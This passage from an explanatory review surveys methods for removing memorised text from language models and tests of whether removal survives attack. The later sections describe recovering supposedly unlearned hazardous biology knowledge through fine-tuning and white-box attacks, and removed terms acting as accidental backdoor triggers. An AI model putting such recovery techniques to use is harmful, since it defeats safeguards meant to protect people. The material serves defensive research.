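The most successful of the 11 methods was BalancedSubnet, which attaches an on–off switch to each weight and trains the switches while the weights stay fixed. A simpler version, Subnet, looks for a small set of weights necessary for reproducing the memorised sequences, then deletes them. Because those weights may also be necessary for other text, BalancedSubnet adds a term to the objective that penalises choosing weights that matter for ordinary sequences.

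Switches are hard to train because a small change to a weight's score usually doesn't flip its switch, so the gradient is zero. Subnet avoids this by using the actual on–off values to calculate the output, then treating the switch as a smooth function to calculate the gradient. BalancedSubnet extends this procedure.

The table shows results for four-layer models. Each cell gives the share of planted sequences that the model still reproduced, followed by its accuracy on number sequences or its perplexity on Wikipedia. Lower perplexity is better.

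| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7%; 97.0% | 99.5%; 97.0% | 13.1%; 56.9 | 100%; 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on other data | 0%; 97.0% | 5.2%; 97.0% | 0%; 51.7 | 0%; 57.6 |
| Deleting neurons by activation | 0%; 87.4% | 0%; 96.4% | 0%; 58.9 | 100%; 63.2 |
| Subnet | 0.8%; 92.8% | 1.1%; 61.6% | 0%; 60.4 | 96.8%; 109.8 |
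| BalancedSubnet | 0.1%; 96.1% | 0%; 96.8% | 0%; 57.2 | 0%; 71.9 |

The Wikipedia backdoor was the hardest test. Of the 11 deletion methods, only BalancedSubnet removed it, and doing so raised perplexity by 14%. The other ten left at least 93% of the backdoored sequences in place. A method that passes a test on noise can therefore still fail on a backdoor.

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that deletion is better than fine-tuning, but the table supports this only on speed. Fine-tuning on data without the planted sequences removed nearly all the memorisation and improved perplexity. As described earlier, training on other text erodes what a model stored about a particular passage. Fine-tuning the Wikipedia models took about an hour, compared with 93 seconds for BalancedSubnet on noise and 918 seconds on the backdoor. The difference matters more for a large model, where five passes through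 the remaining training data would take several times as much compute as the original training run.

They then applied the deletion methods to two Pythia models, using real passages that the models had memorised. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, BalancedSubnet cut the share of passages reproduced from 89.3% to 6.5% in about four minutes, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. Another method cut the share to 1.4%, but it raised perplexity to 34.6 and took ten hours.

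Zhang, Shang and Li got a very different result when they later applied BalancedSubnet to the same model. It still reproduced 86.7% of the passages, and its perplexity fell to 17.2, below that of the unedited model. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model they did remove most of the memorisation, but perplexity reached 31.5, compared with 23.0 in the original study. Their running time for the larger model, 233.42 seconds, is identical to the original figure, so they probably took at least that number from the earlier paper. The conflicting results suggest that BalancedSubnet depends heavily on its settings. Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned these for each model, and a developer would have to do the same.

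### Overwriting a stored detail

Deleting weights does not control what the model outputs instead. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) edit the model to output "mail@domain.com" in place of a memorised email address and "phone_number" in place of a phone number. This avoids DeMem's false address problem, because no one can mistake the placeholders for a real person's details.

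The method treats part of each layer as a lookup table. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a vector to a running total, the hidden state. The last hidden state determines the next token. Each layer's feed-forward block ends with a matrix $W$, the lookup table, which turns an input vector (the key) into an output vector (the value). After "Call Marta Ilves, the piano tuner in Harwick, on 555", each layer's key represents that context, and the values together make 0 the most likely next digit.

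The edit takes four steps:

1. Prompt the model with passages from its training data and list the private details it reproduces, each with the text that came before it.
2. For each detail, use gradient descent to find a final hidden state $x^*$ that makes the placeholder the most likely output.
3. Estimate how much each layer contributed to the original output, and give each layer that share of $x^*$ as its new value.
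4. Change each layer's matrix so that the old key leads to the new value.

In the third step, they sum the outputs of the feed-forward blocks up to layer $l$ and measure how far this sum points in the direction of the final hidden state. The method changes every layer in proportion to its contribution. Earlier editing methods first searched for the few layers responsible for a fact, but other researchers had found that the results of such a search did little to predict where an edit would work.

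The fourth step has an exact solution:

$$\Delta = (V^* - W K^*)\, K^{*\top} \left(K_0 K_0^\top + K^* K^{*\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$K^*$ holds the keys to edit, $V^*$ their new values and $K_0$ a sample of ordinary keys, taken from Wikipedia text. The formula balances two aims, to give the edited keys their new values and to leave the values of ordinary keys unchanged. If there is only one key $k$ to edit, its value moves this fraction of the way to the new one:

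$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = k^\top \left(K_0 K_0^\top\right)^{-1} k$$

The number $s$ is large when the key points in a direction that ordinary text seldom uses. The edit makes 90% of the intended change when $s = 9$, but only half when $s = 1$. An unusual context is therefore easy to edit without side effects, while a common one is harder to edit because other text depends on the same directions.

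Ruzzetti and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and on two smaller GPT-Neo models. They collected 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from the models' public training data. They tried to extract these before and after the edit, prompting with up to 200 tokens of the original text. In some configurations the attacks recovered nothing after the edit, and the models' general language ability was largely unaffected.

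They edit the memorised passage rather than the link between a person and a number because prompts from the training text recover more details than questions that name the person. But this ties the edit to one context. If Marta's number appeared on two pages, the text before it would produce a different key on each, and editing one might not affect the other. They therefore also run attacks that use only the person's name.

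The method is also limited to the details that the developer managed to extract and list in the first step, so any that the extraction attempts missed stay in the model.

### Curvature and shared structure

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) remove memorised text without a list of the passages to remove, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They look for parts of the weights that matter for only a few texts, assuming that recitation depends on those parts.

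Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because even a small change to the right weights stops the model from reproducing the text. Merullo and colleagues argue that when curvature is averaged over many texts, memorisation is instead found in directions with low curvature.

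Suppose there are 1,000 texts. A direction used for grammar has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average curvature is 1. A direction used only for Marta's notice has a curvature of 100 for the notice and 0 for the other 999 texts, so its average is 0.1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove many private details at once and keep the structure that the texts share.

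Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impossible, since it needs a number for every pair of weights. They use an approximation called K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix $W$ at a time. While the model processes about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, the program records which combinations of inputs to the matrix tend to occur together and does the same for the gradients at its output. This gives a set of input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and a set of output directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of components:

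$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The approximate curvature of each component is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The program keeps components in descending order of approximate curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total (60% in the language models), and sets the rest to zero. The edit to OLMo 2 7B changed two matrices in each of three late layers.

They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet and with a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the smallest components of a matrix without using any data. The first column of results covers memorised passages of the kind BalancedSubnet was trained to remove. The second covers memorised historical quotations, which it was not trained on.

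| Method | Web passages still reproduced | Quotations still reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on the text it was trained to remove but left most of the quotations, while the curvature and SVD edits removed most of both. The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit in this model, so these figures alone don't show that curvature explains the curvature edit's success. In the one-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations and the SVD edit left 39.6%, which is better evidence that curvature helps. Both edits still rely on some memorised examples, which Merullo and colleagues used to choose which layers to change.

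The edit didn't affect all abilities equally:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the curvature edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums of this kind or needs rarely used weights to calculate precisely.

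Its losses on factual questions fit the long-tail argument. Accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as the largest city of a country, but dropped by 78% on the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company. A method that removes whatever only a few texts use can't separate Marta's number from a useful fact that is just as rare.

In image classifiers, the same edit removed most of the memorisation and raised accuracy. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures. Before the edit, the models gave 81.6% of these pictures their wrong training label. After it, they did so for 3.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. These classifiers had memorised many wrong labels, whereas the rare details a language model memorises are often correct.

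### Correcting single positions

Even a memorised text is mostly predictable. In Marta's sentence, a model needs memory for her name, her trade and four digits, but it can predict much of the rest from general patterns. Zhang, Shang and Li's Gated Subspace Steering is designed to intervene only where the model relies on memory. It corrects the hidden state at selected positions while the model generates text, and leaves the weights unchanged.

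To find those positions, it compares the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same texts, such as an earlier checkpoint. At each position $t$, it calculates

$$\omega_t = \log p_t - \log q_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the trained model gives to the token in the text, and $q_t$ is the probability the reference model gives it. The difference in log probability is near zero for the digits 555, which both models predict easily. It is about 2.2 for each of the last four digits, which have a probability of 0.89 in the trained model and 0.10 in the reference. The sum over a text, converted to bits, is essentially the compression measure of Morris and colleagues.

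In tests on 1.72 million positions across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30–89% of the total positive difference. The difference was positive at 47–94% of positions, though usually small. A further test compared models that had and had not trained on particular texts, to check that the signal reflects training. Differences measured in one pair of Pythia models identified the positions where training had the most effect in a larger model, with a score of 0.95 (0.5 is chance). The trained model's confidence alone scored 0.48. A model can be confident about a token for many reasons, and comparing it with the reference rules out most of them.

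The reference isn't available during generation, so the method must recognise these positions from the hidden state alone. A preparatory stage finds two directions, a probe $u$ and a steer $v$. It takes the hidden state $h_t$ at every position where $\omega_t$ is positive, together with $g_t$, which shows how the model's log-probability for the memorised tokens changes as the hidden state moves. It then chooses the directions that maximise

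$$u^\top \Big(\sum_{t} h_t\, g_t^\top\Big) v$$

The objective is large when the probe responds strongly at the positions where a correction along the steer would most lower the probability of the memorised token. A constraint fixes the probe's average response at the remaining positions, so it can't score well by responding everywhere. The problem can be solved exactly, without training.

During generation, the method takes three steps at each position:

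1. **Probe:** calculate the response $s = u^\top h$.
2. **Gate:** if the size of $s$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, leave the hidden state unchanged.
3. **Steer:** otherwise, replace $h$ with $h - \beta s v$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

With a threshold of 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, a response of 1 changes nothing, while a response of 3 subtracts 1.5 times the steer. The developer usually sets the threshold so that the gate opens at a chosen share of positions, such as 10%.

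On the TinyMem models, the method removed all measured memorisation of noise and backdoors. Accuracy on number sequences stayed at about 97%, but perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 8–9%. On Pythia 6.9B, the method cut the share of passages reproduced from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. In the original TinyMem study, BalancedSubnet achieved the same reduction with a perplexity of 22.7, so whether the newer method is better depends on which BalancedSubnet results one accepts.

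The method worked least well on secrets repeated in the training data. Zhang, Shang and Li fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on records with personal information. When the data contained three copies of each record, the method cut the share of records reproduced from 77% to 1%, but the model's usefulness score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the model still reproduced 84% of the records. A more cautious gate, which opens only when the probe exceeds the threshold at two positions in a row, did less harm but had no effect on the records with eight copies.

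The two-position gate is also poorly suited to isolated details. In one dataset, 61% of the runs of positive signal were only one position long. For Marta's number, the gate could at best correct the hidden state from the second digit onwards.

### The same comparison during training

TRAP, the fine-tuning method described in the previous section, compares a model with a reference in the same way. It prevents memorisation during fine-tuning rather than removing it from a trained model, but its formula shows what gradient ascent lacks.

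When a token's difference is above the threshold, TRAP multiplies its ordinary gradient by $1 - w$, where $w$ is the weight of the penalty. If $w$ is above 1, the sign reverses and the step becomes gradient ascent. The ascent stops once the difference falls back to the threshold, so the reference model determines the stopping point. In Marta's case, it would stop near a probability of 0.10, whereas the objective in the toy calculation kept lowering the probability.

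If every token stays below a threshold $\tau$, a passage of $L$ tokens can be at most $e^{L\tau}$ times as likely as under the reference. With $\tau = 0.1$, Marta's four digits could be at most 1.5 times as likely. This limit is much tighter than the 7.4-fold limit that differential privacy with $\epsilon = 2$ gives for one copy of her notice. However, it isn't guaranteed, because training may leave some tokens above the threshold.

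Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested TRAP on an extreme form of the long tail, in which 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random four-digit number that the model could only memorise. An ordinary model memorised these almost perfectly, although this did not show in its average loss. TRAP reduced memorisation to near the level of an untrained model and raised the loss on new examples by only a few thousandths. On student essays, the best results came from combining TRAP with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and so limits how much the model can store.

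### What each method needs and costs

The studies used different models and texts, so the costs below are only a rough guide.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The texts to remove | The model's weights | Perplexity from 16.2 to 188.7 (GPT-Neo 1.3B) |
| NPO | The texts and the original model | The model's weights | Moderate on TOFU, severe on TinyMem |
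| DeMem | A sample of memorised passages | The model's weights | Perplexity from 16.2 to 16.7 (GPT-Neo 1.3B), with much overlap left |
| BalancedSubnet | The texts and some ordinary text | Deletes selected weights | Perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7 (Pythia 6.9B), disputed |
| Private memorisation editing | Each detail and the text before it | One matrix in every layer | Little, in its developers' tests |
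| Curvature edit | Ordinary text, and memorised examples to choose layers | Two matrices in each of three layers | About a third of mathematical ability (OLMo 2 7B) |
| Gated Subspace Steering | Memorised texts and a reference model | The hidden state during generation | Perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2 (Pythia 6.9B) |
| TRAP | The fine-tuning data, split in two | The fine-tuning loss | A second model, and half the data for the final one |

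Private memorisation editing is the best fit for a single request like Marta's, because it acts on one known detail and the developer controls the replacement. It would be a poor choice for a novel, because the developer would have to make an edit for every place where the text could continue. A developer who wants less recitation in general, without knowing which texts the model has memorised, would have to use DeMem or a curvature edit and accept either incomplete removal or the loss of rare facts.

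Gated Subspace Steering applies its correction while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. If the developer releases those weights, anyone who downloads them can leave out the correction and have the original model, with everything it memorised. Methods that edit the weights change what a downloader receives, but someone may still be able to recover some of the text from the edited weights.

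Most of the removal rates come from greedy decoding and exact matches, which are lenient tests of removal. Greedy decoding can miss a text that a model often reproduces when it samples, as it did with the passage from *The Great Gatsby*. An edit could therefore pass the test by making a single wrong token slightly more probable than the right one. Merullo and colleagues partly allow for this by also counting suffixes that match at least 75% of the original, token for token. On that measure, the curvature edit left 8.8% of the web passages and 23.8% of the quotations, compared with 3.4% and 16.1% for exact matches.

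## How models behave under attack after removal

Suppose a developer edits a model until it no longer completes Marta Ilves's notice with her phone number. The weakest claim the developer can make is suppression, meaning only that the model doesn't output the number. A stronger claim is erasure, meaning that the model's internal states carry no trace of having memorised the notice. The strongest is equivalence to retraining, meaning that no test could distinguish the edited model from one trained without the notice. Most of the removal results in the previous section measure suppression, which is possible without erasure or equivalence.

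### A model that forgets only in its outputs

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained two very small language models, each with about 810,000 parameters, on the same nine prefixes. They trained the first to memorise fixed continuations. The second had nothing to memorise because each prefix was followed by a new random continuation every time. They then trained the first model to copy the second model's token probabilities (distillation). The memorised continuations never appeared in this training.

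To look for traces, they used a probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state and classifies the text as memorised if the sum is above a threshold. They fitted the probe on all but one of the memorised prefixes and their controls, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each prefix. A probe can't pass this test by learning to recognise one text. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

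| Model | Probability of the memorised text | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the text | 0.98 | 1.403 | 1.000 |
| Never memorised it | 0.000007 | 1.404 | 0.661 |
| Memorised it, then copied the other model | 0.000026 | 1.405 | 0.922 |

The third model appears to have forgotten when only its outputs are tested, but its internal states still separate memorised prefixes from controls far better than those of the model it copied. It therefore achieves suppression but not erasure or equivalence. Distillation compares only outputs, and many different weights give nearly the same outputs, so nothing in the objective changes internal states that don't affect the outputs.

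### Traces of real text

Rupa and Andy also tested language models that had memorised text during ordinary training, including Pythia-70M and Mistral-7B. They used between five and eight familiar texts per model, mostly software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each as a control. A probe could tell a licence from a paraphrase by the wording alone, so they also measured how well it could tell the paraphrase from a second paraphrase, neither of which the model had memorised. The signal they attribute to memorisation is the difference:

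$$g = \text{accuracy}(\text{memorised vs paraphrase}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{paraphrase vs second paraphrase})$$

Averaged over the layers, $g$ was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

Memorisation doesn't explain all of this signal. In Pythia-70M with random weights, $g$ still averaged 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same seven texts. No unlearning method could remove that part of the signal, because it doesn't come from training. The last layer gives better evidence of memorisation, since $g$ there was −0.04 with random weights and 0.24 after training. When the memorised and control texts shared a prefix and had matching vocabulary, the probe's accuracy was only 0.59–0.73.

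They then applied four unlearning methods to Pythia-70M: gradient ascent, NPO, training the model to answer "I don't know", and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal states on the text to forget. The second column shows how far the average log-probability of each memorised token fell. A fall of 1 means a token keeps 37% of its former probability.

| Method | Fall in log-probability per token | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
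|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.2 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| "I don't know" | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |

Gradient ascent and NPO greatly changed the model's outputs and badly damaged the model, but they did not change the probe's accuracy. RMU barely suppressed the text, so its result is not evidence about erasure.

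The sample is very small, with only seven memorised texts and seven controls, so an accuracy of 0.929 would mean 13 correct out of 14. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels at random and took the best of five layers, 5% of the shuffles scored about that high. The experiment also lacks a version of Pythia-70M trained on everything except these texts. The best evidence that traces remain after suppression therefore comes from the tiny models, where such a comparison exists.

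A trace that survives unlearning also doesn't prove that someone could extract the text, because the trace can disappear while the model goes on reciting. In one experiment, Rupa and Andy removed from the hidden state the single direction that the probe relied on. The signal at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the text, and each memorised token kept on average at least 89% of its probability.

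### When a probe's failure looks like erasure

Rupa and Andy's own method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to remove the trace. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{\lambda}{N K} \sum_{d} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( w_d^\top \big[ h_d(m_i) - h_d(c_i) \big] \Big)^2$$

Here $h_d$ is the hidden state at layer $d$, $m_i$ is a memorised text, $c_i$ is its control and $w_d$ is the direction the probe uses. The sum runs over $K$ layers and $N$ pairs of texts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two hidden states in every pair are the same along that direction. Differences in other directions are not penalised, which limits the damage to the rest of the model. On Pythia-70M, the log-probability of memorised tokens fell by 3.25, while perplexity rose only from 191 to 216.

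A new probe fitted after this training had an accuracy of 0.000 at the last layer. The paper's first title described such results as erasing the signature "below chance", but the revised version rejects that interpretation. A probe that gets every answer wrong is as informative as one that gets every answer right, because an attacker can reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which here is 1.000.

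Testing the probe on pairs left out of its fitting may also contribute to the reversal. If training brings the average difference over a small set of pairs to zero, any pair left out must differ in the opposite direction from the rest combined. A probe fitted on the rest would then get that pair wrong, and reversing the probe's answers might not help with texts outside the set.

A tougher test let an attacker choose among eight types of classifier. The best had an accuracy of 0.896, down from 0.955 before the alignment. A later variant of the method brought a linear probe close to chance in the middle layers, but the best non-linear classifier there still reached 0.789. An auditor's negative result therefore applies only to the type of probe and the layer tested.

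### Longer prefixes, coarser weights and further training

A longer prefix is a stricter test of suppression. An edit can be tied to one context, so giving the model more of the surrounding text may bring back the suffix. The test can reveal that suppression has failed, but it doesn't prove that the suffix was erased, because it examines only outputs.

Reducing a model's numerical precision can unintentionally undo unlearning. To save memory, people often round each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. Suppose these values are 0.05 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.231 to 0.228. Both round to 0.25, so rounding erases the change. Rupa and Andy cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) as finding that rounding alone can reverse unlearning. Developers should therefore test the model at the precision people will use.

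The results of further training are harder to interpret because any model can learn a text by training on it, as the toy calculation showed. Quick relearning is evidence of a hidden memory only if the edited model learns the text faster than a model that never trained on it.

Rupa and Andy trained their tiny edited models on the memorised text again and counted the steps until its probability passed 0.90. It took between one and three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. They conclude that the edits had not removed the text, but they don't report how many steps a model that had never memorised it would need. The memorised text's probability stayed below 0.003 when they instead trained an edited model for 50 steps on related text that didn't contain it. However, they cite 2025 work by Hu and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless text did bring back removed content.

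In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, an open language model, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text alone. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology recovered too. The cybersecurity text can't have taught the model biology, so at least some of the biology knowledge must have remained in the weights.

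They also tried to recover the knowledge without training, using attacks that need full access to the model. One of these also needs the original model. Before this attack, nine unlearned models answered 26.5–29.4% of the biology questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Afterwards they answered 55.1–64.8% correctly, compared with 64.5% for the original. The attack's correction is far too small to contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must have come from the unlearned models' own weights. The attack isn't a realistic threat, since an attacker with the original model could just ask it the questions, but it is strong evidence that the knowledge was not erased.

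A different attack, which converts the last layer's hidden state directly into answer probabilities, recovered almost nothing from the same models, and their accuracy stayed at 27.0–28.3%. A developer who had tried only that attack could have concluded that the information was erased when it was only suppressed.

### Errors that removal creates

Hidden knowledge matters to someone who wants the removed material back, but removal can also harm people who ask about something else. Dang and colleagues mainly study this harm. They tested the unlearned models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one version, they replaced a wrong answer to each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the removed biology text. A question about the facial nerve, for example, now had a virus among its answers. This should make a question slightly easier, and the original model's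 accuracy did rise from 58.4% to 59.8%.

Another version used adversarial examples. The attack in the table adds tokens to the prompt that are chosen, using the model's gradients, to make the model err. Three of the nine methods scramble internal states: RMU, its variant Adaptive RMU, and random steering vectors (RSV). The other six combine one of three preference losses with one of two penalties for changing the model's behaviour on other text, KL divergence or mean squared error (MSE). The preference losses are NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal. "With noise" refers to a remedy Dang and colleagues propose. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

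| Method | Ordinary questions | With the removed term | With the removed term, with noise | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 59.8 | – | 40.3 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 33.6 | 40.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 38.5 | 43.5 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 | 35.4 | 31.2 |
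| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 40.7 | 34.3 |
| DPO + KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 | 28.0 | 27.7 |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 | 35.4 | 38.2 |

The unlearned models seemed nearly unaffected on ordinary questions, but a single term from the removed text lowered every model's accuracy, and the model trained with DPO and MSE did no better than guessing.

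The damage under adversarial attack is less clear. Dang and colleagues say that unlearning uniformly reduces robustness, and illustrate this with the first four methods in the table, which scored 33.6%, 38.5%, 39.2% and 35.4% against 40.3% for the original model. Across all nine methods, scores ranged from 28.0% to 40.7%, and NPO with MSE did slightly better than the original. Three other attacks, which misspell words or replace them with synonyms, gave similar results. Across all four attacks, the unlearned model did worse than the original in 34 of 36 comparisons.

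Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. The percentages all fit a test of 285 questions, or five per subject. If the test was that size, RSV got only three fewer questions right than the original model, and chance could move a score by about three percentage points. The unlearned models also started 1.6 to 4.9 points lower on ordinary questions, which probably explains part of the difference. The overall pattern still suggests a loss of robustness, most clearly for the DPO models.

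### Removed words as accidental triggers

Dang and colleagues explain the errors by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack. The comparison is easiest to follow for RMU, which minimises the average of

$$\alpha_f \, \| z_f - c\,u \|^2 \;+\; \alpha_r \, \| z_r - z_r^{\text{ref}} \|^2$$

Here $z_f$ is the hidden state for text to forget, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push $z_f$ along it. In the second term, $z_r$ is the hidden state for text to retain, $z_r^{\text{ref}}$ is its value in the original model, and the two $\alpha$s are weights. The first term trains the model to respond to text about viruses with a meaningless internal state. But the model processes text one token at a time, so it can satisfy this term by linking the meaningless state to particular words. "SARS-CoV-2" then acts like a backdoor trigger, disrupting the model's answer when it appears in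 a question about nerves.

No attacker planted this trigger, and it can do harm without anyone knowing about it. Two further results support the explanation. Terms more typical of the removed documents did more damage, and so did larger values of $c$, which push the hidden state further.

If a disturbance in the hidden state causes the problem, training the model to tolerate disturbances might help. Dang and colleagues therefore add small random noise $\delta$ to the target for retained text, replacing $z_r^{\text{ref}}$ with $z_r^{\text{ref}} + \delta$. They aim to blur the boundary between triggered and ordinary hidden states. For the preference methods, they add the noise inside the original model and use its altered output as the target.

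The noise improved accuracy for all nine models by 3.1 to 31.1 points when the removed term appeared. Against the adversarial examples in the table, it helped four models and hurt five. This suggests that the two weaknesses have different causes. The trigger account explains why a removed word causes errors, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model becomes easier to mislead with tokens unrelated to the removed topic.

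They also offer a theoretical guarantee, an estimate of the probability that the noise cancels the trigger's effect. This is weak support because the probability can never exceed one half. As the noise grows, it overwhelms the trigger's effect, and the loss becomes about as likely to fall as to rise.

The remedy, training with noise, makes removal less secure. Models trained this way relearned the hazardous knowledge faster and recovered more of it when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Even before any attack, they scored 0.5–3.3 points higher on the hazardous questions than models trained without noise.

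Another comparison shows that a failure to forget can look like robustness. Dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, raised the accuracy of NPO with MSE to 58.7% on questions containing the removed term. But that model had no harmful trigger because it had forgotten almost nothing. It still answered 51.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 54.4% before unlearning.

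### Topics are not passages

The Zephyr-7B experiments remove topics, whereas a developer removing Marta's notice wants to stop the model from reproducing one text while keeping all its knowledge of piano tuners and Harwick. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model still recites a passage. The experiments also don't show whether "Harwick" would become a trigger if a developer removed the notice. Removing a single notice would do little to link the word with a meaningless state, and retained text about the town would weaken the link.

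Dang and colleagues did try two of the methods on particular texts, in a supplementary experiment with a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on BBC news articles. They gave the model the opening of an article to forget and measured how much of the wording of its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 57.2 before unlearning. RMU gave these results at three strengths:

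| Strength of RMU ($c$) | Overlap with the removed articles | Score on questions about the removed articles | Score on questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.3 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| 140 | 53.9 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| 150 | 49.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 |

At RMU's highest strength, the model could answer few questions about any of the articles, but its continuations kept 86% of their original overlap. The other method, NPO with KL, left the overlap between 56.4 and 58.6 at every setting. Adding noise to the strongest version of RMU restored much of the model's general knowledge, raising its score from 18.0 to as much as 51.0, but also raised the overlap to 54.3.

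Dang and colleagues regard these settings as badly calibrated, and a wider search might find better ones. But methods that could remove a topic mostly failed to remove memorised wording, and applying them more strongly destroyed knowledge before it removed the text. The finding that removal weakens resistance to attack therefore applies to topic removal in language models of seven or eight billion parameters. It may not hold for the more local edits described in the previous section.

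### Classifiers trained long past fitting their data

The state of the model before removal also affects how much damage removal does. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, studied this mainly in image classifiers. In grokking, a model fits its training data, improves little on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves a lot. Liang and Li compared classifiers stopped before this jump with the same classifiers after it, when they had received five to six times as much training.

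Researchers trained a ResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and then applied methods meant to make it forget 15% of the pictures in two of the ten classes. One method, SCRUB, trains the classifier to match the original model's outputs on the retained pictures and to diverge from them on the pictures to be forgotten. Another, Fisher forgetting, adds noise to the weights that matter most for those pictures.

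| Classifier and method | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on the pictures to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking, no unlearning | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Before grokking, SCRUB | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| Before grokking, Fisher forgetting | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| After grokking, no unlearning | 80.7% | 100% |
| After grokking, SCRUB | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| After grokking, Fisher forgetting | 80.9% | 80.4% |

If removal is meant to be equivalent to retraining without the pictures to forget, the classifier's accuracy on those pictures should be close to its accuracy on new ones. A retrained classifier would still recognise many of them from the other pictures in their classes, just as it recognises new pictures. Liang and Li instead count lower accuracy on the pictures to forget as better. By the equivalence standard, the grokked ResNet did very well after Fisher forgetting, with the two accuracies only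 0.5 points apart. This check is rough because the two classes may be easier or harder than average.

By the same standard, one of their successes counts as a failure. In a simpler image classifier, SCRUB reduced accuracy on the pictures to be forgotten to 3.7% after grokking, compared with 25.1% before it. Random guessing would get 10% right, so the grokked classifier was avoiding the correct labels, which could reveal to an attacker which pictures it had forgotten. Its accuracy on new pictures had also fallen from 64.9% to 27.9%.

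They attribute the better results to a change in the gradients. Before grokking, the ResNet's gradients for pictures to forget and pictures to retain pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.999), so an update that made the model forget one group made it forget the other too. After grokking, the similarity was 0.426, so an update could act on the pictures to forget with less effect on the rest.

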